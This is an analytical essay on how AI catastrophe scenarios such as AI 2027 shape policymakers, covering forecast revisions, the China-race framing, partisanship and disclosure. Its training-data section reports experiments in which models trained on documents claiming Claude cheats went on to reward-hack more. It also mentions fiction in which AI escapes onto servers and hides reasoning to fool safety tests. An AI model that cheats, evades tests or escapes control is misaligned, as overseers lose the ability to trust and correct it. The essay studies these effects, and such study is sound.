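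Slowing AI development could cost a country a great deal, while sheltering from a tornado takes a family half an hour, so legislators have more reason to demand a good record from forecasters. Tornado warnings also come from one agency and expire within the hour, whereas AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and their predicted dates tend to be pushed back, which makes it harder to tell whether a warning was wrong. Legislators may therefore judge all AI forecasters by whichever one they remember.

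### *AI 2027* and its date

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by about the end of that year. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues later published longer timelines, newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the beginning, announced that the catastrophe had been "officially" postponed. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was furious at having been "sold a bill of goods". The wording is Marcus's, but if it describes Krishnan's reaction fairly, the date made the scenario less credible to one official.

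In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. One error was confusing the *mode*, the single most likely year, with the *median*, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 5 per cent in 2030, and spreads the other half over later years, with no year above 5 per cent. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A reporter who compares last year's mode with this year's median will find a three-year delay even if the forecast has not changed. Several newspapers made roughly this comparison. Kokotajlo and his colleagues conceded that the mistake was easy to make, because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently.

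AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts, but it also checked them. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Aggregating individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but the graders thought that method worse and led with the lower figure. In mid-2026 they looked again and put the pace at about 70 to 90 per cent.

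The table shows what these figures would mean if the pace stayed constant from April 2025, when the scenario was published. In the story, the self-improvement lasts throughout 2027, from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would last from 32 (21 ÷ 0.65) to 49 months after publication.

| Pace, compared with the scenario | Self-improvement begins | Superintelligence |
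|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90 per cent | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 70 per cent | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 65 per cent | December 2027 | May 2029 |

In February the graders expected later dates than the last row gives, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. The slower paces in the table still put superintelligence only three to seventeen months later than the story does, though many readers heard that the forecast had collapsed. The revisions have gone both ways, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" An official who dismissed the scenario when the dates moved later would have had reason to look again within months. But the graders were assessing their own forecast, and faster progress on coding tests doesn't show that the later steps of the plot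 are right.

A critic known as titotal showed that a graph Kokotajlo's team had shared online did not represent the typical output of their own model, and the team agreed and apologised. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected the first important step, AI that codes better than the best people, to take about three times longer than the other forecasters did. Readers of the story would not have guessed that its forecasters disagreed so much.

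A year in the title can damage forecasters' credibility, depending on how readers interpret it. Suppose a senator thinks a group of forecasters is equally likely to be sound or alarmist, and that if it is alarmist, a disaster has only a 2 per cent chance of happening by the stated year. The year passes without a disaster. If she understood the sound forecast as a 40 per cent chance, her confidence that the group is sound should fall from 50 to 38 per cent (0.60 ÷ 1.58). If she took the title to mean a 90 per cent chance, it should fall to 9 per cent (0.10 ÷ 1.08). Stating the uncertainty in the text limits the damage only among readers who see it, and many people know a scenario by its title alone, so it won't protect the group much.

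Several other predicted dates will arrive soon. Clymer's title gives AI two years from February 2025, though he said at the time that he didn't expect events to move so fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's forecast to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027" and notes that Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought the forecast was. A hostile speaker could quote all three titles together in the summer of 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this by giving no year, but this also means that their story can never be proved wrong by a date passing. Kokotajlo's group still uses years in its titles. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode on the scenario, mentions a newer work called *AI 2040*.

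### Stories with a Chinese rival

A story about a race with China gives readers a reason to hurry, because the rival is close behind, and a reason to stop, because nobody can control what the winner builds. Readers who believe both points should want an agreement with China, but those who believe only that the rival is close will want to win, for reasons the story has made vivid.

The second message is harder to believe because it is about a kind of machine that nobody has seen, whereas every member of Congress knows about the rivalry with China. Vance's answer on pausing shows a reader accepting one message more readily than the other, although he had the same worry about China before *AI 2027* appeared. Budd and Sacks did not need a story to reach their views either. Budd told *Raw Story* there was no need to slow down "because China's not slowing down", and Sacks says China will win if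 America tests models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks treated the "doomer" outlook itself as a way to lose the race.

Critics of *AI 2027* argue that its plot encourages the uneven reading. The contest with China fills so much of the text that some readers take it for the main subject. Only American systems turn out to be safe, so safety and American victory look like the same goal. In the slowdown ending, the government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of trailing American companies, which one reader thought could be mistaken for a business plan. Marcus similarly complains that the scenario's talking points now appear in Washington's. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were predicting, not recommending. The race ending also offers an answer to the critics, because in it the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other that serves neither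 country.

The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI even after his questions had reminded people of the risk from China. This is somewhat reassuring, but a poll question takes seconds to read and has no plot, so the result may not apply to stories. A proper test would give readers the same catastrophe with a Chinese competitor, an American competitor or no competitor, then ask whether they would support a pause. Even if the version with no competitor produced the most support, it might be a poor choice to publish, since "What about China?" is the first objection an official will raise.

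### Whether the framing has become partisan

By September 2026, some conservative writers were presenting fear of AI as a Democratic cause. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) contrasted Trump with the "doomers" and described Democrats as following the heads of AI companies "in lockstep". *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned on a pause in frontier AI development and an agency with the power to shut systems down.

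Opponents such as Sacks can also tell stories about the future. After the election he predicted that Democrats would create a department to approve AI models and that its officials would demand changes to suppress "dissonant thought", creating a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports the prediction. He has also compared Anthropic's training methods to a "recipe for Frankenstein". A writer who rejects Sacks's prediction as evidence will have to explain why a fictional AI catastrophe deserves more weight.

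The partisan account does not explain votes and bills well. According to the same article, Cruz, who dismissed the warnings as rent-seeking, was negotiating with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. In June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and the company cut off everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. Republicans evidently act on dangerous AI when someone describes the danger in terms they already use, such as national security.

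The left is divided as well. *The American Prospect* mocked Democrats for panicking, and an essay published by the LPE Project, a network of left-wing legal scholars, criticised Sanders for his "flirtations with an AI doom-monger", meaning Yudkowsky. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* reports that 63 per cent of respondents in a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of the public would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated. The question offered only two extremes, so the result is weak evidence of support for any actual bill. Shor's more useful figures from September show that voters' interest in AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, although AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Interest might have risen even if the warnings had produced a general backlash, but the majorities for action in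 both parties would then be surprising.

A conservative columnist at *Townhall* is a small example of fiction about AI catastrophe reaching across the political divide. On 24 July 2026, as news of OpenAI's escaped models was spreading, he finished *Carbon Zero*, a novel by the computer scientist Craig Stanfill in which an AI agent called Xerxes escapes on to the world's servers and takes over other agents. He recognised the premise "from the front pages". He rejected parts of the plot, including a collapse of military discipline, but found the scenario "not unbelievable".

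The novel had advantages with this reader that most of the advocates' stories lack. Its villain is a technology billionaire, it portrays an America damaged by identity politics and an unhinged left, and its author spent forty years building such systems. The machine also stays under its creator's control, so the story is mainly about his wickedness. The column is also partly an advertisement, since it ends with a link for ordering the book at a discount. Even so, the columnist used the novel to make sense of a real incident and took the incident more seriously as a result, which is the effect advocates hope their stories will have.

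### Stories as training data

Some researchers worry that language models might imitate the AI characters in their training text, which includes stories in which AI systems deceive and kill people. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, states the idea with little qualification, writing in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that stories about what AI might be shape what it "actually becomes".

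Experiments give some support to the idea that text about misbehaving AI can make models trained on it misbehave. In early 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a higher score. The models then cheated more, although none of the documents showed how to do it. Ordinary safety training then removed the most serious misbehaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about badly and well behaved AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

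These models were small by current standards, and the researchers added far more text on one theme than any novelist could write. One more story makes very little difference to a collection that already contains many summaries of *The Terminator*. Developers can also filter such stories out or balance them with stories of AI behaving well. Finn notes that Anthropic has trained some models on stories about AI assistants giving sound advice in morally difficult situations. An author who is still worried could ask developers to exclude a story from training. This makes most sense for a text like Growiec's, which includes hidden monologues on how to fool a safety test.

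Stories about AI may influence the people who build it more than the systems themselves. The historian Jill Lepore, whose new book The Indian Express reviewed, argues that technology leaders took their images from science fiction but missed its warnings. Finn's example is Sam Altman, who alluded to *Her*, a film about a lonely man's romance with an operating system, when he introduced a version of ChatGPT. These are anecdotes about famous men, but they suggest a writer can't rely on readers to treat a dystopia as something to avoid.

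### What an author should disclose

A "fiction" label is necessary but has little effect. Readers in Green and Brock's experiments responded to a story similarly whether it was labelled fact or fiction, and people blamed Citrini's memo for a fall in share prices even though Citrini had said it was not a prediction. Readers of a future history usually know that the catastrophe is invented, but they are more likely to be mistaken about the surrounding details, such as whether an experiment in the second chapter took place.

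Wood should mark where the real events end and the invented ones begin, because the list of warnings moves from one to the other without a change of tone. Authors who use living people should say that they made up the dialogue. Authors who offer a forecast should give separate probabilities for the general outcome and the plot, report serious disagreements among themselves, and keep a dated list of revisions where readers of the original will see it. *AI 2027* came with more of this information than any other work in the group, but a reader could still miss FutureSearch's much slower forecast. Authors should also name their funders and the policy they want, since readers who find out later will feel tricked.

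None of this takes much space. The following notice is invented, for a story like the one about the Senate committee:

> *Everything before August 2026 in this account happened, and the notes give sources. Everything after that is made up, including the words of real senators. We think that some catastrophe of this kind has about a 15 per cent chance of happening by 2040, and that this exact sequence has almost none. One of the four of us puts the first figure at 3 per cent. We want Congress to require outside inspections, and a charity that campaigns for them paid for our work.*

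The notice should come before the story, because a reader who stops halfway won't reach an appendix. It should also state, as authors seldom do, that someone else could have written an equally smooth history in which Congress passed the law, the danger never existed, and a commission asked why lawmakers panicked.
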